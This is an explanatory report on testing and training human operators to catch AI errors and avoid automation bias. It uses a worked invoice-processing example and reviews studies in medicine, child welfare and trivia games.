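The order of the tests matters because people can't forget a warning. The tester should begin with an ordinary two-stage test, then ask operators what they expect of the AI, then run a block of new cases with more time or a reward, and only then tell them about the failure and run the last block. Each block needs matched cases. For one operator, a jump from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5 is hard to explain by chance, but a change from 1 to 3 means very little.

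### Asking where operators expect the AI to fail

After operators give their final answers, the tester can ask how many outputs in ten they expect the AI to get right for each kind of case. Someone who says nine out of ten for credit notes doesn't know about the failure. The tester should also ask about kinds of case that the AI handles well, so that the question doesn't hint at the failure. A single question about overall accuracy isn't enough, because people tend to assume that an AI's different abilities are correlated, as *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found.

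People's choices before they see an output also indicate what they expect from an AI. In the trivia tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues let teams mute an AI partner during part of the game so that it couldn't answer on their behalf. Teams muted the AIs up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and appropriately let them answer on literature and military history. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting.

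The teams' knowledge often came late, though. In 73% of cases they muted an AI after the best moment to do so, when it might already have lost them points. An employer could run a similar test by asking operators to choose in advance which kinds of invoice the AI may process alone. If an operator includes credit notes, for example, the employer can see that they trust the AI with those without having to use a questionnaire.

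### Comparing answers with and without the AI

If an operator in the two-stage test rightly refuses to pay a credit note but approves it after seeing the AI's recommendation, they had the skill to avoid the mistake. An operator who approves it before seeing the recommendation may need to learn what a credit note looks like.

The *npj Digital Medicine* nursing study mentioned at the start of the report is an example of people doing worse with AI than they could have alone. According to AI Frontiers, the AI performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. When those cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

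Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that all participants saw the patients' vital signs and lab results, so they had the information they needed to disagree with the AI. They reviewed cases under four conditions: without the AI, with its prediction, with its notes on the relevant data, and with both. The notes had very little influence once the prediction was on the screen as a solid red bar, even when the data didn't support the prediction.

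The researchers say that participants didn't reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong, and they don't attribute the results to a lack of effort. But the four conditions differed only in what the AI displayed. No condition warned participants about the AI's weak cases or rewarded them for checking, so it is hard to tell whether participants didn't know where the AI failed or were relying on the red bar instead of looking at the rest of the screen.

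Operators may also look for errors but use the wrong clues. Gor and colleagues tested how well each of 57 features of the AIs' written explanations predicted, on its own, whether the AI was right and whether the players chose its answer.

| Feature of the explanation | What it predicted | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the question | Whether the AI was right | 76% |
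| Coherent reasoning | Whether the AI was right | 72% |
| Quotations | Whether players chose the answer | 70% |
| Similarity in meaning | Whether players chose the answer | 66% |
| Overlapping words | Whether players chose the answer | 63% |

The only feature among the six best predictors of both was whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence, such as a clue in the question. Players seem to have preferred explanations that looked relevant, although the quality of the reasoning was a better guide.

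The gap is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have rated some highly because it recognised the right answer. Players who didn't know the answer couldn't have used that clue. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time, so always predicting "right" would score 59%, which makes 76% less impressive than it looks. The data also come from team decisions and show only that features and choices were correlated, not that quotations made players trust an answer.

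An employer can look for the same problem by asking operators to mark what made them accept or reject each output. If operators who miss the currency errors repeatedly mark the AI's neat summary of the invoice, and those who catch the errors mark the supplier's address, the employer has found the clue that the first group is missing.

### Disclosing the failure

To test whether operators lack knowledge of the failure, the tester tells them about it and gives them new cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior (2023)* calls this information a behaviour description, which details how an AI performs on a particular group of cases. For the invoices, it might be "The AI treats most credit notes as bills." If the number of operators who catch the errors rises from 1 to 10, most of those 10 hadn't known about the failure.

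The new cases must include right outputs of a similar kind, because a warning can also make people reject everything it seems to cover. Suppose an operator hears that the AI misreads the currency on some foreign invoices, and then rejects all ten of its outputs on foreign invoices, although five are right. The operator knows where the AI fails but still can't tell which outputs are wrong. They may get every payment right if they can work out the currency themselves, but they will gain nothing from the AI on foreign invoices.

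Telling operators that the AI reads handwriting correctly should also lead those who thought it didn't to accept more of its outputs on handwritten invoices. An operator who keeps rejecting them may not believe the tester, or may have a reason unrelated to the AI's accuracy.

### Adding time or a reward

An operator who knows about a failure and can spot it, but still accepts the errors, may lack time or see little point in checking. Doubling the time per case in one block and offering a bonus in another would show which matters more, provided the tester also compares first answers.

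*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of available time on 40 freelance programmers, who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps each person's work would have taken without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the AI saved. For example, someone who took 150 steps on work that would otherwise have taken 250 would score 100 ÷ 250, or 0.40.

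| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average offloading score | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| AI outputs reused with little change | 26% | 12% |
| AI outputs rejected | 16% | 23% |

People with less time handed more of the work to the AI and accepted more of its output. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the experiment can't show whether the hurried programmers also let more mistakes through. They also didn't vary the reward.

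The researchers then interviewed six of the participants about why they had relied on AI as they did. Two had relied on it relatively little, and both said they hadn't known how to use the tool effectively. After seeing examples of other ways to work with it, they said they would have used it more. Distrust is an unlikely explanation for most of the group, since 35 of the 40 participants rated their trust in the AI's output at 4 or 5 out of 5. Padmakumar and colleagues call the interviews anecdotal, and two interviews can't show how common this is. But they are a reason to check whether an operator who rejects most of the AI's correct outputs has ever seen what it does well.

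People at the other extreme had relied heavily on the AI and could remember little about how their own program worked. Four of the seven said in a survey that they could have done the work without the AI, but used it out of habit or to save time. In interviews, some described asking for a "typical" version of a feature and never checking what they got. Operators like these would probably benefit more from time set aside for checking than from another list of known failures.

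### When the operator has a good reason

Some decisions will still look like mistakes after all four tests. Suppose an operator expects the AI to read handwritten invoices correctly but rejects its recommendations to pay them, no matter how much time the operator has. The company may require a manager's signature on anything handwritten, in which case the operator is right and the answer key is wrong. The tester should ask the operator for the reason and have someone who doesn't know the AI's recommendation judge whether that reason is sound.

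A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows why overrides deserve this kind of attention. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect, with help from a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. Some time after introducing the tool in August 2016, the county discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, making some of the displayed scores too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown.

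Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% when the score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. They were also right to be concerned. After an investigation, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others in that range. (Families whom staff chose not to investigate have no such outcome, the same gap in the records as in the bail study.)

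Staff were less consistent when the score was too high. They investigated these families less often than correctly scored ones, but only in the highest range of scores. In that range, the tool marked some cases as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

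The staff may not have detected errors in the scores. They could still see the correct records and had heard the call, so they may have formed their own view of each family and given the score little weight. They investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been mandatory, whatever score they saw. But they hadn't ignored the tool entirely, because the share of such cases they investigated rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards.

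Either way, a manager who scored these employees on how often they followed the tool would have marked them down for some of their best decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the county never expected staff to follow every score, because they have to consider more than risk. They also note that these employees had learned to make the decision before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people who start the job with the tool already in use would resist wrong scores as well as these employees did.

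## Designing training around known failures

Once a tester knows which failures each operator misses and why, a course designer uses the results to decide what to teach, how to teach it, and whether everyone should get the same lessons.

### Choosing what to teach

A course can cover AI in general, the failure modes of one system, or the operator's own weaknesses. General lessons are cheapest because every department can share them, and there is some evidence that they help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes two experiments by Chiang and colleagues. In one, a tutorial on machine learning reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task but had no effect on the others. In the other, telling people that a model may do worse on data unlike its training data reduced their over-reliance in such cases.

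A list of the ways the system fails gives operators something more specific to look for. The list has to be short enough to remember, so the designer should start with the failures that cost the most.

| Kind of case | AI outputs per month | Rejected in the test | Result per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit notes treated as bills | 80 wrong | 13% | 69 errors accepted |
| Currency misread | 60 wrong | 50% | 30 errors accepted |
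| Duplicates approved | 40 wrong | 87% | 5 errors accepted |
| Handwritten invoices read correctly | 300 right | 48% | 145 needless rejections |

Training should cover credit notes first. It should also correct the false belief about handwriting, because if each needless rejection takes ten minutes to sort out, the team loses about 24 hours a month.

Warning operators about cases where the AI is weak helps only if the operators do better than the AI on those cases. If the AI gets 60% of them right and operators working alone get 50% right, a warning could make the results worse. The designer therefore needs the operators' first answers from the two-stage test as well as the AI's error record.

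In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used a simulation to show how much it helps to choose teaching examples using information about the learner. The simulated learners were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. Without teaching, they scored 16.7 points below the best possible result. After 30 examples, the gap was 6.4 points if the program choosing them had information on where the learners made their own errors and how they already used the AI. The gap was 6.9 points without the information on AI use and 13.5 points without the information on errors.

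### Describing where the AI fails

The simplest lesson is a behaviour description, like the earlier warning about credit notes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such descriptions with 225 people, who judged whether hotel or product reviews were real or fake, or classified satellite images or birds. One group worked alone, and another had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw its accuracy on two kinds of case where it did much worse. Together these made up 10 of the 30 cases.

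The descriptions could raise accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's errors on cases with a description and followed the AI more on cases without one. The second effect depends on the list of descriptions being complete. If it leaves out a failure mode, operators may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI is reliable there.

The benefit also varied with how obvious the failures already were and whether people could work out the right answer themselves. The descriptions appeared on screen beside the cases they applied to, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would remember them a month after a course.

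The paper recommends descriptions that are easy to remember, cover common or serious failures, and help people decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. For credit notes, a designer could write: "The AI treats most credit notes as bills. If the heading says 'credit', don't pay."

A description of an AI's failures also has to use features the operator can see. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, asked people to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. They first gave participants a card listing the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. Someone who can't tell whether there is a traffic light can't use those figures. The card's figure of 83% for images without cars is easier to apply.

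Describing a system's limitations in general terms seems to have less effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesson image, the AI gave a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced it. Before starting, participants received one of five introductions:

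- no example assessments
- two examples where the AI was confident
- two examples where it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment

The choice of confident or unconfident examples made no detectable difference. Only the demonstration reliably changed how closely people's ratings of individual assessments matched the AI's performance, and this effect depended on which measure of performance the researchers used. The demonstration had no lasting effect on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. People's ratings didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because they never saw the correct diagnoses.

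Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far people's ratings were from the AI's measured performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But several of those performance measures were calculated from the cases each person saw, so the cases would have accounted for some of the variation even if everyone had given identical ratings. For the ratings themselves, the cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introduction for 5.4%. The experiment also measured only what people thought of the assessments, and they might have acted differently if they had been making the diagnosis.

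### Teaching with selected examples

Operators can also learn a failure mode by working through examples of it. In their 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues taught people when to let an AI answer questions about short passages of text. Each lesson had four steps:

1. The person answers a question or lets the AI answer it.
2. They see the right answer, the AI's answer, and whether using the AI was the better choice.
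3. They see two related questions that call for opposite choices, which show where the lesson stops applying, and a list of words typical of this kind of question.
4. They write a rule in their own words, such as "The AI is bad at questions about football."

A program chose the examples one at a time, each time adding the one that would most reduce the person's errors, assuming the person would make the same choice on all sufficiently similar questions. If people did learn this way, and the same choice was best for all those questions, the chosen set would reduce errors at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

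Real people often drew the wrong conclusions. The simulated AI in the study was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, which should have made its failures easy to learn. After nine lessons, 25 of the 50 people had written accurate rules. Another 14 had written rules that were too broad, too narrow, or based on the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 had written something irrelevant.

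The table shows how closely people's final answers matched the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Taught, accurate rules | Taught, other rules | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.8 | 53.5 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 73.9 | 60.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they gave to the AI | 53.4 | 50.0 | 57.8 |

The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as the untaught group. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the taught group, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. But the 9-point advantage of people who wrote accurate rules isn't good evidence that the rules helped, because careful readers would probably write better rules and answer more questions correctly even if the rules didn't help.

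Even people with accurate rules often failed to apply them. The AI scored only 53.4 on the questions these people gave it, compared with the 46.7 it would have scored alone. It would have scored close to 100 if they had consistently followed their own rules. A course therefore needs to give operators practice in using a rule, as well as check that they can state it.

### Giving people the rule

For the 2023 traffic-light experiment, Mozannar and colleagues had a program write the rules, since so many people had written poor ones. The program first needs a record of people's answers without the AI and of when they choose to use it. It then searches for groups of similar cases where people would do better by changing their habits:

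gain from a rule = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the rule

If people get 30 of 100 night-time images wrong and the AI gets 15 wrong, the rule "use the AI at night" gains 15 correct answers. The program keeps a group only if the gain is large enough and the same choice is best for most of the group's cases.

A language model then describes the group in words. The program looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases within it that don't. The model then revises the description to account for them. In one example, the first description covered highways at night in any weather. After the program found a busy city street that resembled the description, the model added that the highways were uncongested.

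In each lesson, the person judges an example and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, how accurate people and the AI are on that kind of case, and more examples. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

The researchers compared this course with several alternatives and also tried it on multiple-choice exam questions. Each group had about 50 people, and everyone received the introductory card.

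| | Traffic lights, % right | Exam questions, % right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People with the AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After the lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After the lessons, with rules also on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Rules on screen, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| After practice and feedback, without rules | 80.4 | Not tested |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People also used the AI's answer for 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. Since people and the AI were about equally accurate, using the AI more would not by itself have helped. People must have become better at choosing when to use it or at spotting traffic lights themselves. The researchers didn't test people without the AI after the lessons, so it is hard to tell which.

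It is also unclear whether the rules contributed anything. People who practised with feedback but saw no rules scored 2.2 points lower than those who took the full course, which is within the margin of error of about 3.7 points. An employer without the data to generate rules could reasonably start with well-chosen practice cases and feedback.

On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people, so following it was usually the right choice, and people could sometimes see from its explanations that it couldn't find an answer. People who saw rules on screen without taking the lessons scored about 5 points lower and took 6 seconds longer per question than those with the AI alone, though the accuracy drop wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.10). On-screen reminders can help, as the behaviour descriptions did, but an employer should test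 them before adding them to every case.

### Letting people experience failures

A warning that the AI sometimes fails may have little effect on someone who has only seen it succeed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people about failures with letting them experience failures. They trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair.

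The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students but failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults for the others. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and later misidentified another.

| | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed alarms |
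|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

Experiencing failures in training worked much better than a warning, at least for the first failure afterward. By the second, the group that had only been warned had caught up, presumably because they had now experienced a failure too. Training with failures therefore lets operators make that first mistake where it does no harm.

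But experiencing missed alarms didn't help people notice the wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students followed it and ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. People then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look more closely for faults when there was no alarm. Both experiments suggest that people learn about the function they have seen fail. A course on invoices should therefore include every failure mode that operators need to catch, since practice with duplicates may not make them check currencies more carefully.

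Checking more thoroughly doesn't always prevent mistakes either. On earlier faults, students who noticed the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had looked at 49%. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A reminder to check would have made no difference to these students, who needed help interpreting the evidence.

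The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects beginners and experts alike. These experiments are consistent with that conclusion if it means training can't eliminate the bias. But it doesn't justify giving up on training, since two failures during practice cut missed faults from 80% to 18%. That result comes from only about a dozen people per group, tested straight after training.

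Practice sets need many more errors than normal work, or operators would see too few to learn from. Like the tests, they need plenty of correct outputs on similar cases. The trainer should tell operators that the error rate is artificially high. Otherwise they may go back to work believing the AI is wrong half the time.

### Showing people their own mistakes

Some operators reject good advice because they overestimate themselves. A study by He and colleagues tested whether a tutorial could correct this overestimation. In a two-stage test, 249 people answered two batches of six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four in each batch. After each batch, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

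Between the batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial with four more questions. It showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong answers they chose were wrong. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

In the first batch, people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated accurately. The next table shows the results for people who took the tutorial.

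| | Overestimated themselves: before | After | Underestimated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Both groups estimated their scores more accurately after the tutorial. The first group seemed to rely on the AI more appropriately, although none of its improvements met the paper's threshold for significance. The second group did significantly worse on all three measures. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made this group overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it.

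Regression to the mean could explain much of this pattern. The researchers sorted people by subtracting their actual score from their estimate, so a lucky first batch made someone more likely to count as underestimating themselves. Suppose everyone has a 57% chance of getting each question right, the average in this experiment, and guesses that they got three out of six. Even without a tutorial, those who got four or more right in the first batch would fall from an average of 74% to 57% in the second, and those who got two or fewer right would rise from 29% to 57%.

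The ratios also fit this explanation. If the tutorial had made people overconfident or wary of the AI, they should have rejected more of its advice, which would have lowered their RAIR and raised their RSR. Instead, both ratios fell. Each person had at most two chances to resist wrong advice in a batch, so RSR was especially sensitive to luck. Participants' estimates of their own scores would also have improved by chance, because the researchers left out everyone who had estimated accurately the first time.

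Comparing everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't avoids this problem. In the second batch, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, RAIR or RSR by the paper's threshold. The harm to people who underestimate themselves is therefore an unproven risk to guard against. It is plausible because an operator who rightly defers to the AI may stop after learning that they are better than they thought.

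### One course or several

If a self-assessment tutorial can help one person and harm another, it is safer for an employer to give everyone the same exercise with feedback on their own results. The feedback can correct both overestimates and underestimates. Giving the tutorial only to people who overestimate themselves is riskier because a short test will put many people in the wrong group.

In such an exercise, operators say how sure they are of each first answer and later see how often they and the AI were right at each level of confidence. The results show them when to keep their own answer and when to follow the AI. Operators who had been overriding the AI on everything, or always deferring to it, would learn to do so less. Likewise, He and colleagues recommend showing people the strengths and weaknesses of both themselves and the AI. Even with 50 cases at each level, the measured accuracy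 could be off by 10 percentage points or more, so small differences between the operator and the AI shouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

Lessons on failure modes are easier to tailor, because an operator who normally catches one kind of error is unlikely to miss five out of five by chance. Everyone can take the lessons on failures that most of the team misses, and smaller groups can take the rest. An operator who takes an unnecessary lesson on currencies loses half an hour, but the lesson should do no other harm if it includes enough correct outputs.

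Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, offers a framework for fitting such lessons into the work that follows. It has three stages:

- **Understand.** Operators practise on a selected set of failures and on pairs of cases where a small change reverses the AI's answer.
- **Control.** They learn when to accept an output, check it or refer it to someone else. A "calibration card" summarises when the AI is reliable, and the employer marks out "regions of no use", where nobody should follow its recommendations. Operators may also be able to adjust some of the AI's settings, with a record of each change and a way to undo it.
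- **Improve.** The team uses newly discovered failures to update the training, the card and the rules for using the AI.

The framework is an untested proposal. Its main addition to the methods above is teaching operators what to do after they spot a problem, such as whom to tell. An operator who recognises a misread currency but has no way to report it will correct that one invoice and leave colleagues to discover the failure themselves.

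### A plan for the invoice team

Suppose that after seeing the 12 invoice operators' results, the tester asked them what they expected of the AI, gave them more time, and told them about the failures. The table matches each gap to an exercise.

| Gap | Operators | What the follow-up found | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept credit notes as bills | All except 7 | Most had never heard of the failure; a few couldn't recognise a credit note | Description of the failure, then sorting credit notes from bills with feedback |
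| Miss currency errors | 3, 5, 8, 9, 10, 12 | Didn't know which currencies the AI misreads | Pairs of similar invoices, one read correctly and one misread; operators write a rule and test it on new cases |
| Reject handwritten invoices | 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 12 | Believed the AI couldn't read handwriting | The AI's accuracy on handwriting, then 20 handwritten invoices with immediate results |
| Rejects nearly everything | 7 | Thought the AI was right about half the time | The AI's overall accuracy, then the confidence exercise |
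| Accepts nearly everything | 10 | Caught duplicates when given more time | Practice with unannounced errors, along with a lighter workload |

All 12 operators begin with a one-page card that gives the AI's accuracy on each kind of invoice. They then take the credit-note lesson together, including Operator 7, who rejected all the wrong outputs on credit notes but also nearly everything else. The groups for currency and handwriting meet separately, and Operators 3, 8 and 12 attend both.

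The course ends with a mixed set of about 40 invoices that contains every failure mode in no particular order, with as many right outputs as wrong ones. Unlike in the earlier lessons, operators don't know which failure to expect, so they have to recognise which rule applies, as they would at work. The trainer then reviews the results and asks anyone who accepted a wrong output what they looked at. If they opened the right document but misread it, they need more practice with that kind of document rather than another warning.

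Some gaps need a change to the system or the work instead. Most credit notes are labelled as such in the heading, so software could send them to a person without showing an AI recommendation. In the example, credit notes account for 69 of the 104 errors that get through each month, and a reliable filter could stop most of them without anyone having to remember the lesson. The lesson would still be useful until the filter is ready, and afterwards for credit notes with unusual headings.

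Operator 10's workload also matters more than the practice. The review of automation research found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks need their attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. If Operator 10 catches duplicates only when there is time to check, the manager has to provide that time or reduce the checking each invoice needs. For example, the system could display earlier payments of the same amount to the same supplier, so operators wouldn't have to search for them.

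If some operators reject handwritten invoices because company policy requires a manager's signature, a lesson on the AI's accuracy would encourage them to violate that policy. The company should either change the policy or have the system request the signature automatically.

Training also can't help with errors that follow no pattern and leave no visible sign. To catch these in large payments, the company could have a second person enter the details from the original invoice without seeing the AI's output, then compare that entry with the AI's.

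## Measuring whether training worked and keeping the measurement going

If the 12 invoice operators catch more of the AI's errors on another test after their course, the course may have taught them something. But people also improve at a test by taking it, and operators who did badly through bad luck will tend to do better the next time. The operators may also have become more suspicious of every output. To tell these explanations apart, the employer has to plan the evaluation before the course begins.

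### Designing the evaluation

1. Prepare three matched sets of cases that don't appear in the course, for use before training, after training and in a later retest. Rotate the sets among operators, so that an easier set doesn't look like an effect of the course.
2. Divide the operators into two groups at random. Train one group now and the other when the evaluation is over, but test both at the same times.
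3. Leave at least one known failure mode out of the course and include it in every test.
4. Retest everyone after two or three months of normal work, before training the second group.

The effect of the course is the trained group's change minus the untrained group's change. If RSR rises from 0.50 to 0.72 in the trained group and from 0.50 to 0.56 in the untrained group, the course added 0.16, not 0.22. The untrained group could spend the same time on a general talk about AI, which would help show whether the course's content caused the improvement.

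A small team can't measure this precisely. With six operators per group, each with 28 chances to resist wrong advice, the margin of error on the 0.16 is about 0.15, even if the course helps everyone equally. With 20 operators per group, it is about 0.08. An employer with a small team can repeat the evaluation with each new intake and combine the results.

Testing people on the failure mode left out of the course helps to show what they learned. Including correct outputs on similar cases is just as important, for the reason Operator 7 illustrated.

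| Errors of the kind taught | Errors of the kind left out | Right outputs on similar cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught more often | No change | Accepted as often | Operators learned the failure they were taught |
| Caught more often | Caught more often | Accepted as often | Operators check more carefully in general |
| Caught more often | Caught more often | Rejected more often | Operators are more suspicious of everything |
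| Caught more often | Caught less often | Accepted more often | Operators assume the AI is reliable wherever the course gave no warning |

Leaving a failure mode out of the training means knowingly letting staff miss it for a while. The employer should choose one that does little damage, have someone else check those cases in the meantime, and teach staff to spot it as soon as the evaluation ends.

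The later retest matters because operators may forget a rule, or stop checking after weeks in which the AI is nearly always right. Bahner and colleagues tested their engineering students straight after training, so their experiment can't show how long the benefit lasted.

The employer should report both ratios, their sum or d′, final accuracy, and the accuracy of first answers, which shows whether operators have improved at the work itself.

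The results should also include the spread between operators. An average RSR could rise from 0.50 to 0.72 because everyone improved by 0.22, or because half the group improved by 0.44 and the other half did not improve. In the second case, half the group would still accept half of the wrong advice. With 28 chances each, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.08, so only a spread well above that suggests the course did not help some people.

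### Why a higher RSR proves little

The 200-case test can show how two courses with nearly the same effect on RSR differ in value. Before training, a group of operators averages 0.60 on RAIR and 0.50 on RSR. One course only urges people to be sceptical, and the other teaches the AI's failure modes. As before, each operator has 48 chances to take up right advice and 28 to resist wrong advice, and starts out agreeing with the AI on 112 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

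| Group average | Before training | After urging scepticism | After teaching failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Right advice taken up, out of 48 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Wrong advice resisted, out of 28 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| Final answers that overrode the AI | 16.6% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
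| Final answers right | 77.4% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

After the course on scepticism, operators resist 5.6 more pieces of wrong advice but also reject 7.2 more pieces of right advice, so they end up with fewer right answers than before. An employer who measured only RSR would miss this and think the courses about equally good. Most of the gain in RSR comes from operators rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong. If they had become no better at telling the two apart, so that the sum of RAIR and RSR stayed at 1.10, a fall in RAIR to 0.45 would still have raised RSR to 0.65.

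Only the course on failure modes takes the group past the 80% it would score by copying the AI every time.

The course on scepticism could still be worthwhile where wrong advice is dangerous. It prevents 5.6 cases of accepting wrong advice and causes 7.2 cases of rejecting right advice, so it does more good than harm if the first mistake is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the second. The course on failure modes would be better in either case.

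Changing the share of wrong outputs in the test can reverse the result. If the AI were wrong on half of the 200 cases, the same change in ratios after the course on scepticism would raise accuracy from 61.5% to about 66%. A test seeded with many AI errors therefore makes general suspicion look like good judgement. The employer should calculate final accuracy at the AI's normal error rate, using the formula (right answers shared with the AI + RAIR × chances to take up right advice + RSR × chances to resist wrong advice) ÷ all cases.

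### Two trials with trained physicians

Evaluations of real courses often lack some of these parts. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot lecture and chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, says that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is limited. Two randomised trials run from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested physicians who had already taken a course in using AI.

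*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources as they wished.

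The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the model's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the answers. In AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each one, choosing the most likely, and proposing next steps.

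| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the score for the top diagnosis would have been about 62% instead of about 90%. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

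The trial is good evidence that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the training had any effect, because both groups had taken it. Wrong advice might have hurt untrained physicians twice as much, or just as much. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* can't show whether training had an effect either, since all 60 participants in that trial had been trained.

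Measuring the effect of training would take four groups. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Unaltered advice | Flawed advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained physicians | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Trained physicians | 85% | 73% | 12 points |

Here training would have reduced the harm from flawed advice by 8 points. If the trained physicians had also lost 20 points, the course would have improved their diagnoses but not their ability to resist wrong advice. Such a trial would need to be large, because with 22 physicians in each of the four groups and the same precision as the Lahore trial, the margin of error on the 8-point difference would be about 8 points.

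The 20 hours of training also covered language models in general rather than the kinds of case that ChatGPT-4o tended to get wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about courses on known failure modes.

In the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether information on the screen could help. All 72 participants had received training, at least 10 hours of it according to the registration summarised in FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. They evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

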